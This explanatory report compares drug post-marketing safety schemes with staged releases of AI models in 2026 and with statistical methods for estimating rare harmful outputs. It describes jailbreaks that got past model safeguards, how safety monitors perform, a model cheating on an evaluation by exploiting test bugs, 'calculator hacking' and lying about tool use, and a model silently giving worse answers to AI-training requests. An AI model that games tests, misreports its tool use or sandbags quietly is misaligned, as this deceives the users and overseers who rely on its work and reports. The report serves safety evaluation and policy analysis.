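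It is also hard to separate harm from detection in the rest of the results. The FDA took action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required confirmatory studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance helps find harm. It may well do so, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses where it already expected trouble. Of the 33 drugs that went on to ordinary approval, 26 received new warnings, compared with 3 of the 11 that companies withdrew. The drugs that won ordinary approval were presumably not more dangerous, but more people probably took them, and for longer, so doctors had more chances to see reactions.

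A cap might not have led to earlier safety actions. More than half of the first safety actions came over two years after approval, so a two-year limit like the one on exempt vehicles would have expired before then. With fewer patients taking each drug, some of the harms would have taken longer to show up. Fewer people would have been harmed in the meantime, but fewer cancer patients would have received the treatment.

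Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, found that a similar share, 69 percent, of 214 orphan drugs approved by the FDA between 1999 and 2018 had later safety changes. None left the market permanently for safety reasons. The FDA suspended one, the leukaemia drug ponatinib, in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots, and let it return two months later because its benefits still outweighed its risks for a narrower group of patients. The similar results of the two studies are weaker confirmation than they appear, because 45 of the 52 drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied were also orphan drugs.

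Permanent withdrawals for safety are rare in Europe as well. Of the 498 medicines that Bouwman and colleagues studied, 42 had left the market by October 2025, and the companies gave commercial reasons for all but one. The exception was ingenol mebutate, a gel for sun-damaged skin that can turn cancerous. The EU approved it in 2012 after trials with 1,165 people, none of whom had used it for more than three days. It later emerged that users had more skin cancer, and the gel left the market in 2020. Enrolling many more people for three days would not have revealed the risk, because the trials were too short for a cancer to appear.

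Bouwman and colleagues are too generous in concluding from the single safety withdrawal that Europe's plans for monitoring new medicines have been adequate. A system that missed most harms would also produce few withdrawals.

### The first rotavirus vaccine

In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. American health authorities recommended it for all infants. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo had developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. If the vaccine had made no difference, chance would have produced a split at least that uneven about 39 percent of the time. The FDA had no statistical ground for refusing the vaccine, but the label mentioned the cases and the authorities asked doctors to watch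 for more.

By July 1999, infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the national reporting system had 15 reports of intussusception. The timing of these cases stood out, because 13 had followed the first of the three doses and 12 had begun within a week of a dose. The number alone was not remarkable, since some infants develop the condition without the vaccine. The authorities suspended the programme that month, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later studies confirmed the link and estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants.

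If the true figure was 1 in 10,000, the trials would have included about one extra case on average, too few to stand out from those that occur naturally. Spontaneous reporting worked well here because the condition was serious, doctors knew to look for it, and it followed the injection quickly. A harm that took ten years to appear would not have produced such a cluster.

The next two vaccines each went through a trial of more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine. Neither trial found a risk like RotaShield's, and both vaccines came into wide use from 2006. Surveillance later found a much smaller risk of intussusception, between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants in the United States, and health authorities judged the benefits far greater. The delay left children without a widely available vaccine for about seven years, at a time when rotavirus was killing hundreds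 of thousands of them a year, mostly in poor countries.

A capped release might have offered a middle course. If the authorities had allowed RotaShield for only 30,000 infants and checked every one of them two weeks after the first dose, the natural rate of about 50 cases of bowel blockage per 100,000 infants a year would have led them to expect 0.6 cases in those two weeks if the vaccine had no effect, and 3.6 if it added a risk of 1 in 10,000. By agreeing beforehand to stop at three cases, they would have had about a 70 percent chance of catching the problem and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. The vaccine would have caused a blockage in about three infants. The scheme would have required the authorities to know in advance which illness to look for and when.

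### Monitored release

British doctors proposed schemes of this kind in the 1970s, after the heart drug practolol harmed patients. The drug went on sale in 1970, but the first reports of harm came only in 1974. It damaged patients' skin and eyes, and in some it scarred the lining of the abdomen so badly that the bowel became blocked. According to Teeling Smith, practolol had harmed more than 1,000 people in about a million patient-years of use by the time its maker withdrew the tablets in 1976.

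The proposals were called registered, recorded and monitored release. In all of them, doctors who prescribed a new drug would answer periodic questions about what had happened to a first cohort of patients, whether or not they suspected the drug was the cause. By 1979 the government's Committee on Safety of Medicines was consulting on its own version, in which doctors would give details of all significant events in a sample of patients (Hansard, 1979).

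Most of these schemes would have monitored the first patients without stopping anybody else from taking the drug. One proposal quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment would have added a stage of restricted release, in effect a quantity cap, between clinical trials and general sale. The length of this stage would have depended on the drug and the disease. The rationale was that by the time doctors had fully monitored 5,000 to 10,000 patients, many more people would already have taken the drug, so any serious harm among those patients would have been repeated outside the group.

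It might have worked for practolol. A thousand cases in a million patient-years is one per 1,000 patient-years, so a cohort of 10,000 could have produced about ten cases a year once the damage began to appear. The damage developed slowly, though, so doctors would have had to follow the patients for several years.

A cohort of that size would have been too small for benoxaprofen. Teeling Smith puts the death rate at about 1 in 10,000, mostly among frail, elderly patients. In an early monitoring experiment, a research unit at Southampton asked 9,000 doctors about 16,000 patients on benoxaprofen or one other drug. The unit found three cases of liver damage possibly linked with benoxaprofen, when it would have expected two without the drug. One extra case was not enough to justify a warning. A cap of 10,000 patients would have prevented most of the deaths while it lasted, but regulators would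 probably have found nothing wrong and lifted it.

Cost was a further objection. Teeling Smith cites an estimate that monitoring 100,000 patients for three years on each of 20 new drugs would cost £420 million a year at 1982 prices. He assumed that such a programme would have caught three drug disasters over 20 years and saved 51 lives in each, the number he calculated for benoxaprofen. That comes to £55 million per life saved. His employer, the Office of Health Economics, was hardly neutral. The British drug industry's association had founded it, as Teeling-Smith (1980), *Question of Balance*, acknowledges. The £55 million figure counts only reported deaths. If doctors reported just 6 percent of deaths, in line with the review of under-reporting, the cost per life would fall to about £3 million. The figure also leaves out people who were harmed but survived, including most of practolol's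 victims. Even so, £420 million a year was a lot for a health service to spend on monitoring 20 drugs.

Britain probably had two main reasons for not adopting monitored release as a general rule: the cost, and the limited statistical power of any cohort it could afford to detect adverse reactions. The health minister, Gerard Vaughan, told Parliament that he was looking for improvements within the resources available, according to Hansard. It was also unclear who should be in charge. In *Monitoring adverse reactions to new drugs* (1977), Lawson and Henry considered the government's committee, a medical college and a drug company, and thought none of them ideal. The National Health Service also offered a cheaper way. Its pharmacists sent their prescriptions to a central office for payment, so the Southampton unit could find the first users of a new drug and write to their doctors without restricting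 sales. It later did this for many new drugs, usually with a target of about 10,000 patients.

In 1979 the US Senate passed a bill that would have let the FDA limit a drug's distribution if it could not otherwise find the drug safe and effective. The bill would also have let the agency require up to five years of surveillance. The House of Representatives did not act on it.

Japan has gone furthest in watching the first patients closely. Since 2001, companies have had to carry out early post-marketing phase vigilance for about the first six months of sales. Their representatives visit hospitals before the first delivery and keep in touch every few weeks afterwards, asking doctors to use the drug carefully and report serious reactions at once. This focuses attention on the months when doctors know least about a drug, but it doesn't restrict sales. Shipments of the five drugs covered in *Bias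 in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* generally kept growing after launch.

For some drugs, Japanese regulators also require all-case surveillance, which is closer to monitored release. *Postmarketing all-case surveillance trends and contribution to safety measures* traces its use from 1999 to 2019, when regulators often approved urgently needed drugs without a confirmatory trial. The company must register every patient who takes the drug until it has data on an agreed number, and it generally supplies only hospitals that agree to take part. The agreed number determines how long the company must track every patient, but it doesn't limit how many patients may take the drug in that time.

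## Staged access to AI models, by developers' choice and at government request

Under staged access, a developer opens an AI model to a small group first and to more users later. The developer usually keeps more control over the model than a drug company has over tablets it has sold, because the model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents. Customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), a remote connection that lets the developer refuse any request or cut off any customer at once.

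### What a developer can limit

The simplest limit is on the number of customers, but a single customer can be a company whose product gives many people access to the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), such companies can tag each request with an identifier for the user who made it, which lets OpenAI act against one abusive user without cutting off the rest.

A developer can also limit how much each customer uses a model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when Anthropic brought the model back in July, subscribers on several plans could at first use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. The limit probably had more to do with scarce computing power than with safety, but capping requests comes closer to limiting exposure than capping the number of customers does.

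A developer can withhold features that make a model more dangerous, such as fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data and may weaken its refusals. Scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work through long tasks, is harder to control because customers with API access can write their own, even if the developer keeps its version private.

Developers can also sell a model widely while tightly limiting access to a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems.

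All of this control disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and pass on copies. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and noted that users who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust. A regulator could delay publication but could not withdraw the model afterwards.

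### GPT-2 and the changing meaning of staged release

The term "staged release" comes from OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a text generator whose weights it published in four sizes over nine months. OpenAI began with the smallest and used the intervals to look for problems. Anybody could download each version, so the stages limited how capable the available model was, but not how many people had it. If OpenAI had found problems with the third version, it could have withheld the fourth, but copies of the third would have stayed in circulation.

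Most leading models are now available only through an API or the developer's own products, and the term has become vaguer. It can mean almost any release in which the developer limits access at first while it finds and fixes faults. For example, a developer might admit a few users whom it can watch closely, or open the model to everyone but hold back fine-tuning.

Giving a new model to a small group first adds little protection if the model can do little that public models can't, or if the developer has tested it well and can reliably block misuse. In 2026 hacking ability became the main reason for staging releases, because the new models were much better at hacking and nobody could promise that the safeguards would hold.

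### Mythos Preview and tiered cyber access

Anthropic chose to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected government and technology partners so they could find and patch security holes in their software. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the companies in this group as maintaining critical infrastructure. Partners in the programme, called Project Glasswing, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic argued at the time that the model was too dangerous to release broadly, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

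Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Its partners could learn a great deal about flaws in their own software, but much less about how the model would behave with the general public. To learn about that behavior, Anthropic relied mainly on red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 before its launch.

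OpenAI gives users different levels of access to GPT-5.6. Its ordinary safeguards are meant to stop customers from using the model to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale or to chain several exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) into one attack. Members of the Trusted Access for Cyber programme can do more security work, such as analysing malware and checking whether a patch works, in systems they have permission to test. Individuals have to verify their identity, and organisations apply for their teams. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) adds that individual members needed hardware-backed passkeys by 1 September to keep their access. A similar programme for biology admits only vetted organisations, and monitoring continues under both programmes.

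OpenAI's access tiers work more like the American restrictions on thalidomide than like a quantity limit. OpenAI sets conditions for joining but has announced no maximum number of members and no end date for the tiers. It says it starts conservatively and improves its safeguards based on what it learns from real-world use. Much of that learning would have to come from use by the general public, because trusted members have different safeguards.

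### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, it received an export-control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic disputed the decision but complied.

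The directive set no limit on numbers, so every American could have kept using Fable 5 as much as before. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Exposure fell to zero within hours, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published.

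While the model had no customers, Anthropic also got no new evidence from customer use. It used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and Anthropic did not publish how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts complaints from some users, soon after the model's return, about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

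CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for cutting off every foreign user looks weak in hindsight, though officials may not have had those results on 12 June.

Access returned in two steps. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but mentioned no change for Fable 5 in its letter. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government was relying on who the users were. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. On 9 July, Mythos 5 was still limited to a small group of American organisations, according to Quartz.

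### Twenty companies for GPT-5.6

Before the release of GPT-5.6, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office asked OpenAI to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time Washington had made such a request of an American AI company in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

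OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. According to Axios, it knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the number of customers to around 20. The preview opened on 26 June through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but ChatGPT users had to wait.

This was a true quantity limit, and it was low by OpenAI's usual standards. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 and gave feedback before the company released it in April, according to NeuronFeed's summary of OpenAI's safety report.

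While the 20 companies used GPT-5.6, CAISI tested it, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director were involved. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

### What the preview could reveal in thirteen days

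OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. Thirteen days is long enough to find common problems of this kind. If a company sends 10,000 requests a day and the safeguards wrongly block one in 1,000, its staff will see about 130 false blocks in that time.

The small number of companies is a bigger problem than the short time, since requests from one company tend to resemble each other. Suppose the safeguards wrongly block a kind of work that one company in 20 does. If OpenAI had picked its 20 partners at random, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of them did that work. With 200 partners, the chance would be close to zero. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the preview partners could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. Any work they did on those versions provided little evidence of how often the ordinary safeguards would block people.

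A wide release reveals false blocks much faster than a limited one. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Users had also objected that Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to requests for help training advanced AI models. Anthropic quickly changed this and began openly passing such requests to a weaker model. False blocks annoy people and can hold up security work, but a developer can usually correct them after release, so they are a weak reason to keep a model from the public.

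Misuse is a better reason to limit access, but testers, rather than the 20 trusted companies, had to provide the evidence about attacks. OpenAI published one safety report, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), when the preview opened and another at general release. The table compares the two reports' accounts of the safeguards.

| Measure | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology test cases that the monitors caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
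| High-risk cybersecurity test cases that the monitors caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Harmless biology requests that GPT-5.6 Sol did not wrongly refuse | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Success rate of the best automated universal jailbreak after fixes | 0% | 0% |
| Private red-team groups | No results given | Four groups; OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch |
| UK AISI | No results given | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

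The first four rows hardly change. They come from prepared tests, whose results the preview's customers could affect only if OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to their feedback. The one-point fall in cybersecurity may mean nothing.

The most important new information came from outside testers at the British institute. Within hours, they often developed a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works on many forbidden requests. Some of their jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy.

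These tests did not depend on the preview's customers. The four private groups had been testing since 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview began. OpenAI gained thirteen extra days to fix what testers found, but a delay with no customers would have given it the same time. The main advantages of the cap over a delay were that 20 companies could use the model sooner and OpenAI could hear about false blocks.

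The government's two decisions also don't seem to follow a single standard. It shut off Fable 5 to foreigners over a technique that Anthropic considered minor, at a time when no tester had found a universal jailbreak for that model. It raised no public objection to the general release of GPT-5.6, although British testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round. Differences in hacking ability explain little of this. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, OpenAI reports 73.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78 percent for Mythos 5.

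### What came out of the preview in public

OpenAI has published very little about what it learned from the preview's customers. In its July announcement, it says it worked with expert organisations and trusted partners to test and strengthen the safeguards, but it doesn't say how often they blocked legitimate work or which changes followed from customers' feedback. OpenAI also added an option in ChatGPT and Codex to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Customers may have prompted this, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

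The customer results OpenAI published concern the quality of the product. Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps, found that GPT-5.6 needed about 25 percent fewer steps than the previous model and got stuck less often. OpenAI's announcement quotes 20 early customers, including Cursor, Notion, Cisco and Figma. OpenAI doesn't say whether these were the companies the government had approved.

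CAISI does not appear to have published its findings on GPT-5.6 either. In June, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. OpenAI's account of how outsiders tested the safeguards covers the British institute and the four private groups, but not CAISI. The public therefore doesn't know what concerns the federal reviewers raised, or whether any justified limiting the model to 20 companies.

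METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, published its own assessment on the day the preview opened. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but caught the model cheating so often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test, that METR did not consider the result reliable. This finding was useful to have before release, and a handful of testers could produce it without any customers using the model.

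The public record does not show whether 20 companies were too few to reveal the important false blocks, or whether five would have worked as well, so a regulator setting the next cap would have little evidence to use.

### The testing framework and later releases

President Trump's order of 2 June was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements with a regular process. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had planned to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

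The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the agencies must also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Latham & Watkins (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for designing the voluntary framework for early government access.

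The threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how many people will use it. That makes sense for single-event harm, where even a few users may be too many. Although the framework is voluntary, a company that declines to take part runs some risk of a compulsory order later, because the government could again use the export-control powers behind the Fable 5 directive.

Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to have its own staff work alongside the testers. It has also promised to notify officials when it learns of a serious jailbreak.

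With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal has four criteria:

1. How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find or obtain it.

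Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right, since much weaker models could do the same things. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to tighten or lift a limit. Neither intervention in June had a published rule for that decision. However, the companies the limit would apply to are writing the scale, so the government would need to check their scores.

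A cap on one version of a model can quickly become irrelevant, as later releases show. On 6 August OpenAI announced more capable models for ChatGPT and began replacing the old ones that day for both free and paying users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The update included a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that only about 20 companies had been able to use six weeks earlier. Codex users stayed on the July version, so two models with the same name were in use at once.

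OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. Astra was publicly available by early December, so any restricted stage after the announcement lasted less than three weeks. The federal framework is voluntary and its measurements are classified, so outsiders can't tell from a public launch whether government testers had the model first, or what they found.

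## Estimating rare AI failures before wide release

A safety test of an AI model usually contains hundreds or thousands of requests, but a popular model soon answers billions. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If a model answers 1,000 test requests without a dangerous reply, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, which at ChatGPT's volume would produce 7.5 million dangerous replies a day. A failure that happens once in a million replies would almost certainly not appear in the test, yet it would happen 2,500 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that failures nobody saw during development will become prominent after release. A capped preview narrows the gap between testing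 and wide use, but requests from a few similar customers provide much less information than the same number from varied customers.

Unlike a drug trial, which can give each patient a first dose only once, an AI developer can send a model the same request 10,000 times. Because the model's output is partly random, it may refuse on most tries and comply on a few. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests and five small models whose weights are public. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Developers can also keep conversations from an old model and replay them with a new one.

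### Forecasting from the worst requests

A request's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it will show the behaviour in question. This probability is practically zero for most requests, and much of the risk comes from the few where it is highest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the requests a model will get when there are far more of them than the test contained.

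They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score spreads out probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near zero. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

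log(share of requests that score above s) = a × s + b

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test request and convert it into a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of test requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to those ten points, which gives a and b.
4. For a deployment of n requests, set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

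Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 requests. On the fitted line, the top 1 percent of requests have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent have a probability of at least one in 10,000. These two probabilities correspond to scores of −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in requests raises the highest score by about 0.41.

| Requests | Highest score | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst request |
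|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

With only one answer to each test request, the developer would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Yet if users send 100,000 such requests once each, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is a little over 10 percent, because many requests that are nearly as bad as the worst add to the risk. Small errors in the line can also change the forecast substantially. If the line had put the top 0.1 percent at one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

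Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using model-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how bad the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

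The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have been off by a factor of more than a thousand. Larger tests reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 test requests to about 22 with 1,000.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate exactly without collecting any answers. This measure misses every other way of giving the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment that collected repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

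The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the test contained, which adversaries in particular may not do. The researchers also forecast at most about a thousandfold beyond the test, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold jump. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying the method to live traffic, using the highest elicitation probability so far to help estimate how much longer a deployment could continue at low risk. For a capped deployment, this could give a warning before the first serious failure, which a count of failures can't do.

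### Replaying old conversations

A developer with an earlier model on the market has a more realistic source of test requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays its users' conversations:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything after each one.
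2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another AI model, the grader, check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the replies for new kinds.
4. Use the share of replies that show each kind as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing hateful content and lying about the results of a web search. They compared replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases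 (92 percent), while the hard prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremist content. No model gave an extremist reply to those prompts, so they could not predict a change. Still, replay also correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the large changes across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

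The results were weaker on the test the researchers had chosen in advance. Their main hypothesis was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's 20 rates better than assuming the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). Replay came closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it can't use replay only where replay works best.

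The researchers' original forecasts, made before GPT-5.4's release, did not significantly outperform the hard prompts or the assumption of no change. After the release, the researchers improved their software and froze new forecasts before looking at the real rates. The new forecasts beat the hard prompts (p = 0.006). But after seeing the real rates, the researchers corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look less accurate than they were, and Replay's advantage shrank (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction at that stage, they don't treat the final result as confirmation.

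The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

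In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. According to the forecast, this behaviour should have almost disappeared, but it became three times as common. Replay did better at discovering the problem. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that searching replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is just one success, because calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in these releases.

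To find out why some forecasts were so far off, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. If changes in what users asked had caused the errors, this should have removed them. The largest errors remained, so the main cause was probably that the replay software ran the model slightly differently from the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers think was the main difference.

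Replay is harder when a model acts through tools, because letting an unreleased model edit files or send messages on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses instead, and tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When a judge model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

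Models also rarely recognise replay as a test, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of sessions from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

Replay still depends on counting failures, so it can't measure very rare ones. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 12,500 times daily. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays would have about a 10 percent chance of producing it.

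### Estimating outputs too rare to count

Researchers can measure some rarer failures by making them common on purpose. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal signals as it writes. They then use importance sampling, which means they collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

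For example, suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimated failure rate of the original is 100/500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Testing the original model directly with 500 tries would have a 95 percent chance of producing no harmful answers.

In their experiments, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The failure rate also depended heavily on wording. Qwen2.5-7B had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 45 percent chance when the question asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently". A low failure rate on one wording is therefore poor evidence about how the model will respond when the next user words the question differently. Angell and colleagues got useful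 forecasts by estimating the rate for thousands of rewordings and applying extreme value theory to those estimates, much as Jones and colleagues do.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a grader that reliably recognises harm. The unsafe version also has to produce all the main kinds of harmful answer that the original might give. If it keeps producing one kind and rarely or never produces another, the estimate will usually be too low, and the mistake may not be visible in the sample.

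Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tackle this problem by training the unsafe version to produce the rare output more often while penalising it for differing too much from the original. For the rarest outputs they tested, with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But they used two small models, and most of the rare outputs were particular words, so they could calculate the true rates. A failure such as an agent deleting a company's database is much harder to define and check.

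Liu and colleagues estimate the rate of harmful answers without building an unsafe version of the model. Their method pauses the original model several times while it writes many answers, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward harm and drops some of the others. It adjusts how much each answer counts so that the final estimate remains correct on average. If a regulator later broadens its definition of harm, the developer can reuse the same answers. When the researchers broadened the definition in a story-writing experiment, the true rate rose more than sixfold. Most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2 percent of the new rate, while two methods built around the original definition gave estimates about 60 percent too low.

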